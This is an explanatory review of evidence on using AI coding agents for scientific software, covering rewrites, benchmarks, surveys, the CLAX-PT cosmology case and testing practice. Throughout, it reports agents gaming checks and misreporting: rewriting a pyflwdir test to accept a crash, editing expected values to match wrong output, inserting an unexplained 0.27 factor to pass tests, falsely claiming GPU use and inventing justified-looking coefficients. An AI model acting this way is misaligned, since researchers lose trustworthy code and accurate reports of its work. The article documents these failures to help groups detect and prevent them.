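| MHCflurry, which predicts targets for immune cells | New neural-network library; nearly 10,000 lines | Its developers: the old predictions, within small tolerances | Agreement on 315 test combinations |
| rustar-aligner | Rewrite in Rust of STAR, an unmaintained program that maps RNA sequences to a genome | The contributors: the same result as STAR for each sequence | Over 99.8% agreement on 10,000 yeast sequences |
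| RustQC | 15 quality-control tools merged into one | Philip Ewels of the company Seqera: the old tools' output | 15 hours 34 minutes cut to 15 minutes |
| HelixForge, which inserts known mutations into real data | Move to a graphics processor | The team at the company MinosAI: matched runs against the standard tool | About 60 times faster; error in mutation frequency more than halved |
| hifiasm, a genome assembler | Faster versions of its slowest steps | Suyash Shringarpure of OpenAI: unchanged ordering of sequences | 25% less running time on simulated data, 15% on human data |
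| cyvcf2, which reads files of genetic variants | New build and release process | The maintainers: existing tests and review | No figure given |
| bayesm | Rewrite of selected functions in Rust | Bai and Ho: averages within 0.25 standard deviations of the original's | 2.3 to 9.5 times faster on the main benchmark |
| HI.SIM, which simulates DNA sequences | Small local speed-ups | Ho framed the task; the agent built the tests for byte-identical output | 31% less running time |

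Developers had already tried and failed to do some of this work. MHCflurry's developers had tried several times to move off their ageing neural-network library, and in 2025 Sergey Feldman spent a week trying with an early agent, ported one component and gave up. Feldman now thinks the job was practically impossible before Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or an equivalent model. A year after that attempt, two agents taking turns writing and reviewing finished the port in about seven weeks, and the new version loads the old trained models unchanged. The basic bayesm rewrite took less than five hours of an engineer's time.

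A rewrite can also improve the original tool. FastQC's developer did not want a Rust version to replace the widely used quality-control program, so Ewels moved the improvements into the original Java code, which became three times faster.

In seven of the eight projects, people put most of their effort into the checks. Ewels, who had little experience of Rust, compared the new code's output with that of the old tools on real data from several organisms rather than reading the code line by line. The first version took days, and matching the old output took another month. The agent usually noticed the remaining differences but tended to declare them "scientifically valid" and move on. In the STAR rewrite, trials inside a full analysis pipeline exposed faults that affected other programs. For example, quality scores were offset by 33, which doubled the reported average quality, and missing fields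 degraded later estimates of gene activity.

OpenAI sells coding agents, and its staff coordinated the report and ran or helped run three of the projects (hifiasm, bayesm and HI.SIM). MinosAI keeps HelixForge's source code private and offers the tool as a hosted service. But the MHCflurry and STAR teams relied partly or wholly on Claude Code, which is made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The contributors also describe their agents' failures in detail.

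The selection of projects is a bigger limitation than the authors' interest in the results. Li and colleagues collected accounts of work that groups had already done without a common protocol, and they did not rerun every benchmark. Most judgements about time saved are the contributors' own. A group that abandoned its port would have had little reason to send in a case study, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the report. Most of the projects also had a reference to compare results against. They are good evidence that agents can do demanding work when a reference exists, but little evidence of how agents would handle an analysis without one.

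### When the agent can't see the tests

*SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark of 119 tasks from 98 public code repositories in 20 scientific fields. The agent receives the code as it stood before a repair, a description of the problem, the scientific background it needs and some public tests. After the agent submits its work, a separate system runs private tests that vary the input sizes, boundary conditions or order of the data. The agent completes a task only if every private test passes.

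Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came first, completing 47.9% of tasks and averaging 96.6% on the public tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed every public test on all 119 tasks but completed 42.0% of them. It could have accurately reported "all tests pass" each time, even though more than half of its repairs were wrong or incomplete.

Xu and colleagues sorted the failures into four kinds. Added up over the eight agents they tested, the counts are as follows.

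| Kind of failure | What happened | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete repair | The agent fixed one part and left others inconsistent with it | 211 |
| Wrong science | The repair rested on a wrong definition or concept | 177 |
| Failure to generalise | The repair worked for the visible case but not for related ones | 153 |
| Surface repair | The agent removed the symptom without finding its cause | 98 |

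In one task, for example, brain-scan software must correct the sign of several related signals, and fixing only one file loader would leave the other routes through the program wrong. In another, the code converts the units of a grid but not those of a cutoff, which is close to the geologist's mistake. The mix of failures differs between agents. Opus 5 had only two failures from surface repairs but 24 from wrong science, which a person without the relevant training is least likely to spot.

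Giving agents more scientific explanation did not reliably improve their results. Xu and colleagues compared performance on 91 tasks with and without extra background such as equations, excerpts from papers and expert guidance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 29 tasks with the background and 33 without it, while the weaker DeepSeek-V4-flash completed 21 with it and 15 without. These differences are small, and the researchers do not treat them as statistically established. They suspect that an explanation can help by ruling out wrong repairs, but can also make an agent persist with a poor idea.

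The headline score is not an error rate for everyday research code, because the benchmark excludes easy repairs and nobody reviewed the work before submission. Opus 5 passed 75% of the private tests on average, but one missed case fails a whole task. The scores also date from August 2026, and newer models would probably do better. Models of that generation also scored low on a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, where the top score in the mathematical sciences was 33.3% and the second-highest in engineering was 14.8%.

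Passing a benchmark's tests doesn't guarantee that code is acceptable. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* mentions a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that a popular general benchmark counted as correct.

The field report and the benchmark are more consistent than their headlines suggest, because in both, agents were good at meeting the targets they could see. The agents that ported MHCflurry and STAR could compare their output with the old program's any number of times, and people kept improving the comparison. Xu's agents had only the public tests, and nearly always passed them. A group that delegates code should therefore first ask how much of the intended science its visible checks cover.

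### Ten runs of three fisheries models

Ecologists have tested agents on ordinary analyses that start from data rather than faulty code. Seascapemodels' *AI agents can create convincing ecological models* (2026), written by one of the researchers, describes a study that Brown and colleagues published in *Fish and Fisheries*. The team gave an agent detailed specifications for three tasks: relating fish numbers to coral habitat with a regression model, fitting a growth curve, and calculating yield per recruit, the catch a fishery can expect from each young fish that enters it. Four language models attempted each task ten times, and the team scored the accuracy, the code and the written report.

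Accuracy varied substantially between runs, and some mistakes recurred. Both Claude models repeatedly applied natural mortality to the youngest age class in the yield calculation, although the specification told them not to. A simple version of the calculation shows why this is hard to see. If M is the natural death rate and F is the death rate from fishing, then:

fish alive next year = fish alive this year × e^−(M + F)

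The calculation should start with one fish, but if the code applies natural mortality first, it starts with e^−M fish. If M is 0.2, for example, that is 0.82 fish, and every later catch comes out 18% too low. The curve of catch against fishing effort keeps its shape, so the plot looks normal.

The researchers also deliberately left a standard step, checking for collinearity, out of the regression specification. Collinearity occurs when two predictors rise and fall together so closely that a model can't reliably separate their effects. The predictors were strongly collinear, but no agent checked for this, and the models ran and produced results that looked coherent.

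The study used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 and two variants of the open model Kimi K2, all well behind current models, so its scores probably understate what agents can do now. Its design is still useful to a group deciding whether to delegate, because one good run is weak evidence about the next, and comparing several runs can expose an error that appears in only some of them. Comparison won't expose an error that an agent makes nearly every time, as with the mortality rule. Seascapemodels recommends agents to scientists with strong quantitative training and warns that inexperienced researchers may produce analyses they can't evaluate.

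### How researchers check AI code now

The best evidence on current habits comes from a survey of scientists who program, *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025). It ran from 10 July to 25 August 2025, and 868 of its 1,272 responses met the criteria for analysis. Students and less experienced programmers adopted AI tools most. People felt more productive with the tools if they had less programming experience or made less use of testing, code review and version control. The strongest predictor of feeling productive was how many lines of generated code a person usually accepted at once.

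The survey measured how productive respondents felt, not whether their code was correct. Beginners may really gain the most from help. The abstract of the paper's first version, *More code, less validation* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025), ended with a concern about the integrity of research code. The later abstract omits this concern, and its more cautious wording suits a survey that can't link respondents' habits to actual errors.

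The same survey invited users of AI tools to describe one recent task and how they had judged the result. O'Brien and colleagues analysed 527 of these accounts and could classify 506. Researchers most often delegated data handling (24% of accounts) and visualisation (20%), the kind of work that is hardest to check. Only 5% of accounts described translation between languages or libraries, where the old code can serve as a reference.

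The most common check was running the code, which 53% of the accounts mention. About 23% mention looking at the output, 19% reading the code and 16% looking at a plot. Stronger evidence was less common. 9% mention consulting documentation, published work or reference code, and 8% mention comparing the output with an earlier or known result. Only 3% mention a test suite and 2% a review by another person.

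Respondents may have done more checking than they wrote down, and the researchers counted a vague "I tested it" as running the code. The sample is almost entirely American. ChatGPT was the main tool for 62% of respondents and only seven people named Claude Code, so most accounts describe people who asked a chatbot for code and ran it themselves. An agent now runs the code before it reports back, so running it again, the most popular check, adds little.

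Respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that they could do the task unaided, that the tool could do it, and that they could evaluate the tool's output. Less experienced programmers trusted the tool more than themselves, while experienced programmers trusted themselves more. Respondents' confidence in their evaluation rose with their confidence in the tool and in themselves, but had no reliable link to the checks they described. The statistical comparison covered only the five most common checks, so it can't show whether people who write tests are rightly more confident. But a colleague's assurance that the AI's code is fine may reflect their general trust in the tool, so the group should ask what they compared the code's output with.

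### When a group lacks the expertise to delegate

Understanding the analysis matters more than programming skill. Ewels delegated a large program in a language he barely knew, but he had worked with the original quality-control tools for ten years and knew what their output should be. A skilled programmer who had never heard of collinearity could have read every line of the ecologists' regression code and found nothing wrong.

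Reading an agent's code is a poor substitute for knowing the science, particularly when the code is long. R-bloggers' *Vibe coding with AI agents is not for scientists* (2025) warns that agents write long, crash-resistant scripts in which a typical R user will struggle to find a small but important mistake. *ReplicationBench* (2025), a test of whether agents can replicate astrophysics papers, found that they sometimes replaced the requested method with a simpler one even when they had the full procedure. Experts could identify such errors, which were not necessarily obvious to anyone else.

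A workable rule is to delegate code for a published result only if at least one member of the group can test it and diagnose failures without the agent's help. Before the work starts, that person must be able to write down a case with a known answer that a plausible but wrong program would fail. If a check later fails, they must be able to work out whether the fault is in the code, the check or the scientific assumptions.

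The HelixForge team needed the second ability when one of its own audits raised a false alarm. The agent changed the program in response, and people had to recognise that the fault was in the audit. The geologist, who only needed to try a dip of 60 degrees, would pass this test. A student who wants an agent to fit a Bayesian model but can't say what a failed fit looks like would fail it.

A group that fails the test can ask a collaborator for the known case, or use an established package instead of new code. Asking the agent for the known case doesn't solve the problem, because nobody in the group could tell whether its answer was right. The group can still use an agent for exploratory work, as long as someone checks any resulting numbers before they go into a paper.

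## Writing the specification and the rules for the agent

The geologist asked for a dip correction without mentioning that the data file gives dips in degrees. A sentence giving the unit could have prevented the error. A specification is a written description of what the code must compute and how accurately. Project rules cover how the agent must work, such as which files it may not edit and when it must stop and ask. Groups usually keep both in a plain text file in the project folder, often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session.

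Giving a model written facts makes a large difference when it can't know them from its training. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) invented four programming libraries and asked language models to convert code from each library's old version to its new one. Without the conversion rules, the models completed none of 154 attempts. With the rules in the prompt, 299 of 300 attempts met at least 9 of the 12 requirements. Research projects have many such facts, for example that the lengths from one field season are in feet.

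### What to settle before the agent starts

For the borehole task, a usable specification fits in a short table.

| What to settle | Entry for the borehole task |
|---|---|
| Equation | True thickness = drilled length × cos(dip) |
| Units and conventions | Length in metres; dip in degrees from the horizontal; convert to radians before taking the cosine |
| Valid inputs | 40 boreholes in the file; length above 0; dip from 0 to 60 degrees |
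| Tolerance | Within 0.01 m of values worked by hand, such as 10.0 m for a length of 20.0 m and a dip of 60 degrees |
| Exclusions | Drop a borehole only if its "status" field reads "abandoned"; print how many were dropped |
| Protected files | The raw data and the group's own tests |
| If the agent can't finish | Stop, name the missing fact or failing check, and leave the old figure in place |

Writing a convention down may not be enough to make an agent follow it. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026) describes supervising Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through a two-week calculation in particle physics. When the project used non-standard conventions, the model kept returning to the textbook ones, even after Schwartz had made it write down the project's own. It therefore helps to pair each convention with a worked example that gives a different number under the more common convention. The 60-degree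 case in the table does this for degrees and radians.

A tolerance needs a reason. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to build a program that predicts the afterglow of the Big Bang. The program was meant to agree to within 0.1% with CLASS, an established program for the same calculation, because CLASS and its main alternative typically agree to about that level. The borehole tolerance is much tighter than the uncertainty of field measurements because it applies to arithmetic. The specification should also give the range of inputs over which the tolerance must hold. Mishra-Sharma's program came within 1% of CLASS across its various outputs, but did not match it acceptably in every regime.

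An instruction to exclude data should name the exact field to filter on. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that had to order goods only from American vendors. The database had a country field, but the agent guessed each vendor's nationality from its name. A researcher who asks an agent to "exclude the control sites" risks a similar guess if some sites merely have "control" in their names.

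The last row of the table matters because many agents carry on when they lack something essential. When Mohammadi's team removed every fact that a task depended on, the agents reported that they were blocked in only 17 of 46 attempts (37%). Claude Opus reported this in all eight of its attempts, while GPT-5 produced a confident wrong result in all eight of its own.

A specification can make "this can't work, for the following reason" an acceptable result, because the task is sometimes impossible. In The Transmitter's *AI-assisted coding*, Russell Poldrack describes asking Claude Code to rewrite a brain-imaging tool to run faster on a Mac's graphics processor. The agent wrongly reported that the new version used the processor, and the new version ran much more slowly than the original. After several hours of debugging, the agent worked out that the algorithm Poldrack had given it couldn't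 run on that processor. Schwartz told the model to show each calculation or "say 'I don't know'", but found that such instructions helped only a little.

Agents also stop too early. Schwartz's agent announced that it was ready for the second stage of the project after finishing 7 of the 14 tasks in the first. An agent should therefore list which tasks it has finished, which it has not started and which it could not do.

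Somebody has to keep the file current, because an outdated rule can be worse than no rule. Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents a written coding standard that contradicted the working code around it, and the agents followed the standard in all 39 trials. In a further test, agents made the better choice 100% of the time with a correct standard, 33% with only the existing code as a guide, and 0% with a standard that required the worse choice. If a laboratory changes a sensor's calibration and leaves the old constant in CLAUDE.md, the agent may well change correct code to match the old constant.

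### Stopping when an input is missing

*Writing scientific code using agents*, a guide from a laboratory at the Fred Hutch cancer research centre in Seattle, explains that a data analysis should halt as soon as the data differ from what the researcher expected. Otherwise, the program turns a gap in the data into a number. Most professional programmers want a program to keep running, which suits a web server because it should survive bad input from strangers. Models have learned from general software, so they tend to write code that fills a gap with a default value.

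Suppose that some boreholes have no recorded dip. An agent might write this:

```python
dip = float(row["dip_deg"] or 0)
```

If the cell is blank, the code uses zero, so a borehole that should give 18.1 metres gives the full drilled length of 20.0. If 3 of the 40 records are blank, the average thickness rises by less than 1%, and nobody is likely to notice. The safer version stops:

```python
if row["dip_deg"] == "":
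    raise ValueError(f"Borehole {row['id']}: no dip recorded")
dip = float(row["dip_deg"])
```

The geologist now has to decide whether to measure the dip again, use the value from a neighbouring hole or leave the borehole out. Any of these may be reasonable, and the methods section can state the choice. *Ten simple rules for effective use of generative AI for code development* (King, Abowd and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a wildfire resilience index, where missing values kept appearing in the map layers. The team decided explicitly how to fill or mask them and tested the awkward cases.

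Fred Hutch also recommends making the program check the data against facts in the dataset's original description, such as the number of sequences or the largest plausible number of mutations. These checks can't catch a wrong value that looks normal, such as a dip of 52 that someone typed as 25.

Agents follow rules less reliably when the rules oppose their habits, as a rule against defaults does. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 models on written rules of the kind that projects put in their instruction files. The models followed 72.1% to 85.9% of all the rules, but only 66.1% to 78.6% of those that opposed what models do unprompted. The exact percentages are uncertain because another model judged most of the results, and in an earlier check its verdicts matched a human's only 69% of the time. But the gap was larger, about 13 percentage points on average, among the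 rules that a program could check without a judge.

A group should therefore test that the code stops, and keep the agent from editing that test. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) describes a case in which an agent did edit such a test. In pyflwdir, a Python package for river data, a test required a clear error message when two inputs were missing. The program instead crashed later, when it tried to subtract one missing value from another. The agent rewrote the test to expect the accidental crash, and the test passed.

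Read-only permissions, or a separate copy of the tests that the group runs itself, protect against edits to the tests even if the agent ignores a written request not to make them. King's team enforced its limits through settings that restricted its agents to the relevant project folders. Mishra-Sharma let the agent update its own instruction file during the work, which is useful for notes, but tolerances and exclusions belong in a file that only people can change.

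### Fifty-seven sessions on a cosmology program

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes in detail how an agent worked under such rules. Nguyen, a physicist, supervised Claude Code for 57 sessions over 12 working days while it built CLAX-PT, a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. An established program, CLASS-PT, served as reference code.

Nguyen set the rules before the agent wrote anything. Tests came before code, so the agent always had target values. Each session began with no memory of the last, so a shared log recorded what had worked and failed. The agent had to test at several sets of cosmological parameters, and it could not use "fudge factors", meaning numbers tuned only to make a test pass. Even a 0.2% error in a failing test meant there was a bug to find.

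Nguyen documented 15 issues. The agent solved ten alone, usually by comparing intermediate values with the reference until it found where they diverged. In one case it had spaced a grid evenly where the method needed logarithmic spacing. Two more went faster because Nguyen noticed that a result had the wrong overall size, which comparing the curves' shapes could not reveal. The last three needed Nguyen's judgment to redesign part of the program, reject a tuned number, and choose the formula that replaced it.

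The design problem took up more than half of the project. Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, which also reflects the galaxy's own motion toward or away from Earth. That motion makes clustering look different along the line of sight than across it, so the program has to average its predictions over the viewing angle. After 24 sessions, the three outputs that ignore this effect agreed with the reference to within 1%, but the six that include it were wrong by 8% to 86%.

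The agent had used a shortcut for the averaging. Sound waves in the early universe left a ripple in the distribution of galaxies, and the large-scale motion of matter has since blurred it. If this damping, D, is the same in every direction, it can come outside the average:

average of [A(μ) × D] = D × average of A(μ)

Here μ is the cosine of the angle to the line of sight, and A(μ) is the rest of the calculation. The program can then compute the averages of A once and store them. But motion along the line of sight makes the damping stronger in that direction, so D also depends on μ and has to stay inside the average. No adjustment to the stored values could make all six outputs correct.

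Over 33 sessions, the agent changed coefficients, added terms and compared matrices with the reference, but each repair improved one output while making another worse. The log stopped it from repeating attempts, but every new attempt kept the same design. Nguyen eventually told the agent that the design itself might be wrong and asked it to reconsider. The agent defended the design and went back to adjusting coefficients.

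The agent changed its approach only when Nguyen named the missing physics, damping that varies with direction. In its first sessions, it had found two relevant parts of CLASS-PT and chosen to copy the simpler one. It now identified the other as the one it needed. In a single session, it rebuilt the calculation to evaluate the full expression at a set of angles and average the results numerically. Four of the six outputs then agreed to within 1%, and the other two differed by 1% to 2%.

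Nguyen's remedy is to have a person review the approach if 5 to 10 sessions pass without steady improvement. Nguyen estimates this would have caught the problem around session 30 instead of session 56.

### The factor of 0.27

The two remaining errors were in a simpler part of the prediction, which the program calculated as

smooth part + e^(−Σ²k²) × (1 + Σ²k²) × ripple

where k sets the scale of the clustering and Σ the strength of the damping. The agent multiplied the correction in brackets by an adjustable factor, tried values from 0 to 1, and found that 0.27 brought all nine outputs within 1% of the reference. It saved the change with every test passing. But 0.27 corresponds to nothing in CLASS-PT or in the theory.

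The agent had chosen the factor to make the tests pass at one setting, so only tests at other settings could expose it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the correct output is 100 + 10g, where g is a property of the universe that the user can change. The code leaves out the 10g term, and the agent adds a constant to make up the difference. The constant that works at g = 0.7 is 7, but at g = 1 it would have to be 10, so a test there would fail.

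| g | Correct output | Output with the constant 7 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 107 | 1.9% too high |
| 0.7 | 107 | 107 | None |
| 0.9 | 109 | 107 | 1.8% too low |

With a tolerance of 1%, the code passes at g = 0.7 and fails at the other two settings, because it uses a constant for a quantity that changes with g. The settings have to be far enough apart for the test to catch this. At g = 0.65 the error is only about 0.5%, so the wrong code still passes.

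In CLAX-PT, a check that set the 0.27 factor to zero exposed it. Errors in other outputs rose above 1%, which suggested that the factor was compensating for a fault in the structure. Nguyen also asked whether the factor had a meaning in the theory or had been copied from CLASS-PT, and the agent confirmed that it came from neither. Testing at several settings did not expose the factor. Nguyen writes that such tests had been part of the project from the start, but also that the tests the factor passed used the same standard cosmology to which the agent had tuned it. The agent added the factor and removed it within 50 minutes, so perhaps nobody ran the wider tests in between.

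The correct fix was to let the damping vary with direction in this part of the calculation too. This took three lines of code, and all nine outputs then passed without any tuned numbers.

The written rules already banned fudge factors. The agent did not report a violation because it treated 0.27 as a free parameter in an existing formula. This reading fitted the wording of the rule, since the theory does contain legitimate free parameters, each of which stands for a particular physical effect. But the rule was meant to exclude numbers that nobody could explain.

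A rule that is easier to check would require the agent to give the equation or line of reference code behind every new constant, and to stop and ask if there is none. Nguyen suggests making that question compulsory and automatically rerunning the tests with each tuned number set to an extreme value. Someone still has to open the cited source. When Schwartz asked an agent to check some formulas, it invented coefficients and wrote plausible justifications for them.

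### How far one case can be trusted

The split of ten, two and three issues is approximate. Nguyen supervised the project, classified the issues and wrote the paper. The development log records each repair but not who proposed it, so the classification depends on Nguyen's memory and the agent's review of its own session logs. Nguyen accepts that 13 or 14 issues would be a reasonable total. The issue-by-issue list marks 11 entries as the agent's independent work, including the introduction of 0.27, and only two as needing the physicist.

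Nguyen stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the case can't show how often a physicist's advice would have misdirected an agent that was making progress. No one tested whether a plain hint to look at the other part of CLASS-PT would have worked as well as the physics advice. Nguyen concludes that the supervision rules, more than the model's ability, determined whether the code was trustworthy. That goes beyond the evidence, because the project used only one set of rules and one family of models. The work also dates from April 2026, and a newer model might re-examine its own design sooner.

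Similar failures elsewhere make the case more convincing. Mishra-Sharma's agent tested for a while at only one parameter setting. Schwartz's agent adjusted parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the error. When asked for an uncertainty band, it dropped one source of uncertainty because the variations looked too large, then smoothed the curve. These accounts are not fully independent, since all three physicists used Claude, and CLAX-PT builds on a program that Nguyen and Mishra-Sharma worked on together.

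### Published rules with a recorded failure behind them

Scientists have begun to publish rules for this kind of work. Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues (2025), including Poldrack, drew on their own experience with the tools in *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science*. King and colleagues developed their ten rules in discussions among environmental scientists and illustrated each with the wildfire project. Neither team tested whether groups that follow its rules make fewer errors. Each of the following rules addresses a recorded failure, which is weaker evidence than such a test would provide but does show that the problem occurs.

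| Rule | Who recommends it | Recorded failure |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests first and watch for changes to them | Bridgeford and colleagues | The pyflwdir agent rewrote a test to accept the wrong error |
| Stop when something required is missing | Fred Hutch | Agents guessed facts that Mohammadi and colleagues had removed |
| Allow no unexplained constants | Nguyen | The factor of 0.27 |
| Test at several settings | Nguyen | The agent supervised by Mishra-Sharma tested at one |
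| Watch progress and step in when it stalls | Bridgeford and colleagues; Nguyen | 33 sessions inside an unsuitable design |
| Know the subject before delegating | Bridgeford and colleagues; King and colleagues | Poldrack's hours on an algorithm that couldn't run on the processor |
| Start a new session when a long one goes astray | Bridgeford and colleagues; King and colleagues | The wildfire team's agent ignored earlier results |

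The evidence for the last rule is mixed. During long sessions with changing goals, the wildfire team's model began to suggest complicated workarounds that ignored what it had already tried. Starting a new session with a short summary of past decisions restored the quality. The team attributed the problem to "context rot", the tendency of models to lose track of details in long conversations, but that diagnosis came from the model itself. Mohammadi and colleagues tested for such forgetting and found none. They stated 16 requirements once, then gave the agent up to 96 unrelated tasks in a row, and it met every requirement throughout all seven trials. A conversation full of failed attempts and shifting goals may do more harm than length alone. In either case, starting a new session takes little effort if the specification is in a file and not only in the old conversation.

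This standard excludes some sensible advice. For example, King's team recommends giving an agent the least access it needs, but reports no accident in the wildfire project that prompted the rule. The case for the rule comes from ordinary computer security, and the rule takes little effort to follow. Other recommendations, such as choosing a tool to suit the task or preparing for a future with less coding, are too general to tell whether an agent or a group has broken them.

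## Testing scientific code independently of the agent

Written rules can prevent some mistakes, but somebody still has to check that the finished code is right. Agents usually offer their own tests as evidence. These tests can mislead because the same agent chooses the cases, works out the expected answers and decides what a failure means, so one misunderstanding can affect every step.

The number of tests an agent writes is a poor guide to whether its code is correct. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on 500 repairs to ordinary Python software. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote new test files for 97.6% of the problems and solved 63.4%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them for only 2.4% and solved 71.8%. Models differ in many other ways, so a comparison within each model is more informative. When the researchers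 changed the instructions of four models to encourage or discourage new test files, the number of problems each model solved changed by at most 13 out of 500. The test files also contained fewer assertions, which compare a value with an expected one, than commands that only print a value and so don't fail when it is wrong.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, tested whether an agent's passing checks were related to the fault it was repairing by rerunning each check on the original, faulty code. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46.0% gave no evidence that the fault was gone. In their example, a program formats dates wrongly for some countries, and a test that only checks that the output is text passes both before and after the repair. In 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted its repair with no better evidence than checks like this one. The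 flat-bed test in the borehole task has the same weakness.

### Seventeen finite element tasks

The most detailed evidence about scientific code comes from *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, November 2026), a study of the finite element method. Engineers use this method to predict how a structure behaves by dividing it into small pieces called elements, approximating how each one deforms, and combining the results. The study's 17 tasks included problems about bending plates, metal that deforms permanently and structures that vibrate, and each task came with a detailed specification. The study counted a program as correct if its output matched that of a reference program on a fixed set of inputs.

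Fifteen models first wrote each program five times without running any code. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 87.1% of its programs correct. In a separate exercise the models wrote tests, and a test succeeded only if it accepted the reference program and rejected programs with known faults. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded with 49.9% of its tests, while GPT-6 Astra led with 82.6%. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna wrote only 54.1% of the programs correctly but came third at writing tests, with 74.3%. A group therefore can't assume that a model good at writing code is also good at writing tests.

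Six of the models then worked as agents that could run and revise their code. The two set-ups were SimpleAgent, which only let the model run Python and submit a program, and OpenHands, a general framework for coding agents. Running the code helped some models a great deal. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 32.9% correct to 65.9% with SimpleAgent. But of the 926 programs the agents submitted in 1,020 runs, 249 (27%) were wrong.

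In all 249 cases, the agent checked its work in some way before submitting it. Hamdi and colleagues sorted the weaknesses in those checks into six kinds, and a submission could have more than one kind.

| Weakness in the agent's checking | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Thin coverage | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a perfect cube; the program failed on a distorted mesh |
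| Generic checks | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 accepted general properties, such as a symmetric stiffness matrix, as proof; the program failed on a distorted mesh |
| Shared error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in both the code and the expected results; four of five independent checks failed |
| Test changed to fit wrong output | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its own wrong one |
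| Untested late change | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna edited a formula after its tests had passed; the new version gave impossible negative values |
| Test too lenient to fail | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would have passed |

Thin coverage and generic checks occurred together in 55% of the cases. Like a flat bed, a perfect cube is a poor test because incorrect code can pass it. Its edges are equal and meet at right angles, so a formula that is wrong for distorted elements can still give the right answer.

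These percentages describe only the wrong submissions. Hamdi and colleagues did not examine how agents checked the correct ones, so the study can't show that agents with correct programs had tested more thoroughly. Language models did most of the sorting. Three models classified each case, and a fourth settled the 145 cases where they disagreed.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Hamdi and colleagues report both the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds and the chance that all three do. These rates can differ greatly. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of five attempts at a task. Of the ten possible groups of three attempts, all contain at least one success, because only two attempts failed, but only one group consists entirely of successes. The two rates are 100% and 10%.

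With SimpleAgent, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of succeeding in all three. No model working alone as an agent had more than a 78.8% chance of succeeding in all three. The 96.5% is useful only to a group that can tell which of the three programs is right, which requires an independent test. A group that delegates the task once and accepts the result has the average success rate of 85.9%.

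An agent can repeat the same mistake across attempts, as in the fisheries models, so choosing the most common answer is not a safe substitute for independent tests. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) ran older models five times on each of 50 software repair problems. On 19 of them, GPT-5 submitted a repair all five times, and every one was wrong. Its wrong repairs for the same problem were much more alike than repairs for different problems, though some similarity is inevitable when all five attempts edit the same code.

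### A separate coder and tester

Hamdi and colleagues also divided the work between two agents, a coder that wrote the program and a tester that received the specification and a compiled version of the program, which it could run but not read. The tester wrote its own tests, reran them on each new version, described the failures to the coder and decided when to submit. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, the chance of all three attempts succeeding was 88.8%, compared with 84.7% when the roles were reversed.

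In one run, Fable's first program for a rubber-like material matched the exact answer for uniform stretching to about ten decimal places. Astra, the tester, tried other loads and meshes and found failures. One test moved every point on the boundary by the same amount, but the inside didn't move with it as it should have. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative. The third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the researchers' own checks.

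The trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the second agent, because neither Astra nor Fable worked alone as an agent in the study. Astra had scored 68.8% on the stricter measure and Fable 79.4% without running any code, so some of the gain may come from being able to run and revise code. As tester, Fable approved six wrong programs out of 85, all from two tasks that used the same unusual triangular element.

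### What a passing self-written test predicts

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) measured how well an agent's last test predicts the result of an independent one. Ten agents built 73 software features in stages, extending their own earlier code. The researchers ran hidden tests after every stage without telling the agents the results.

The agent's last self-written test passed in 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so the agent's own test was almost no help in predicting whether the hidden tests would pass. When the previous stage had failed, only 24.5% of stages that ended with a passing self-written test also passed the hidden tests, because agents seldom noticed the faults in the code they were building on.

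The last test failed in 367 stages, and in 321 of these the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before it started. The agent had run the same test on the starting code to confirm this in only 23 of the 321.

Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent seemed to have tested every requirement and its tests passed, but the hidden tests failed. Vague specifications were not the main cause of these failures, since the specifications stated the missed behaviour outright in 34 cases and implied it in 12 more. In the other 14, it followed from the existing code.

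These features came from ordinary software, and the hidden tests also required the exact names and interfaces in the specification. An agent's own test of a single numerical function might better predict whether the code is correct. But the finite element study found the same kinds of mistake, including wrong expected values, in scientific code.

A group can take expected answers from outside the agent's code, choose the test cases itself, and withhold some of the tests. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that had access to the tests while writing a software library satisfied them with a throwaway demonstration and left the library itself unused or missing. Without the tests, agents built too little of the library. A sensible compromise is to show the agent some cases and hold back others that vary the inputs.

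### Comparison with reference code

Comparing the outputs of the new program and the reference code on the same inputs catches any fault that changes the output for those inputs by more than the tolerance. The inputs should include difficult cases, such as distorted meshes or steep dips, and cover several settings, because a tuned number like the correction factor in CLAX-PT can pass the test at a single setting.

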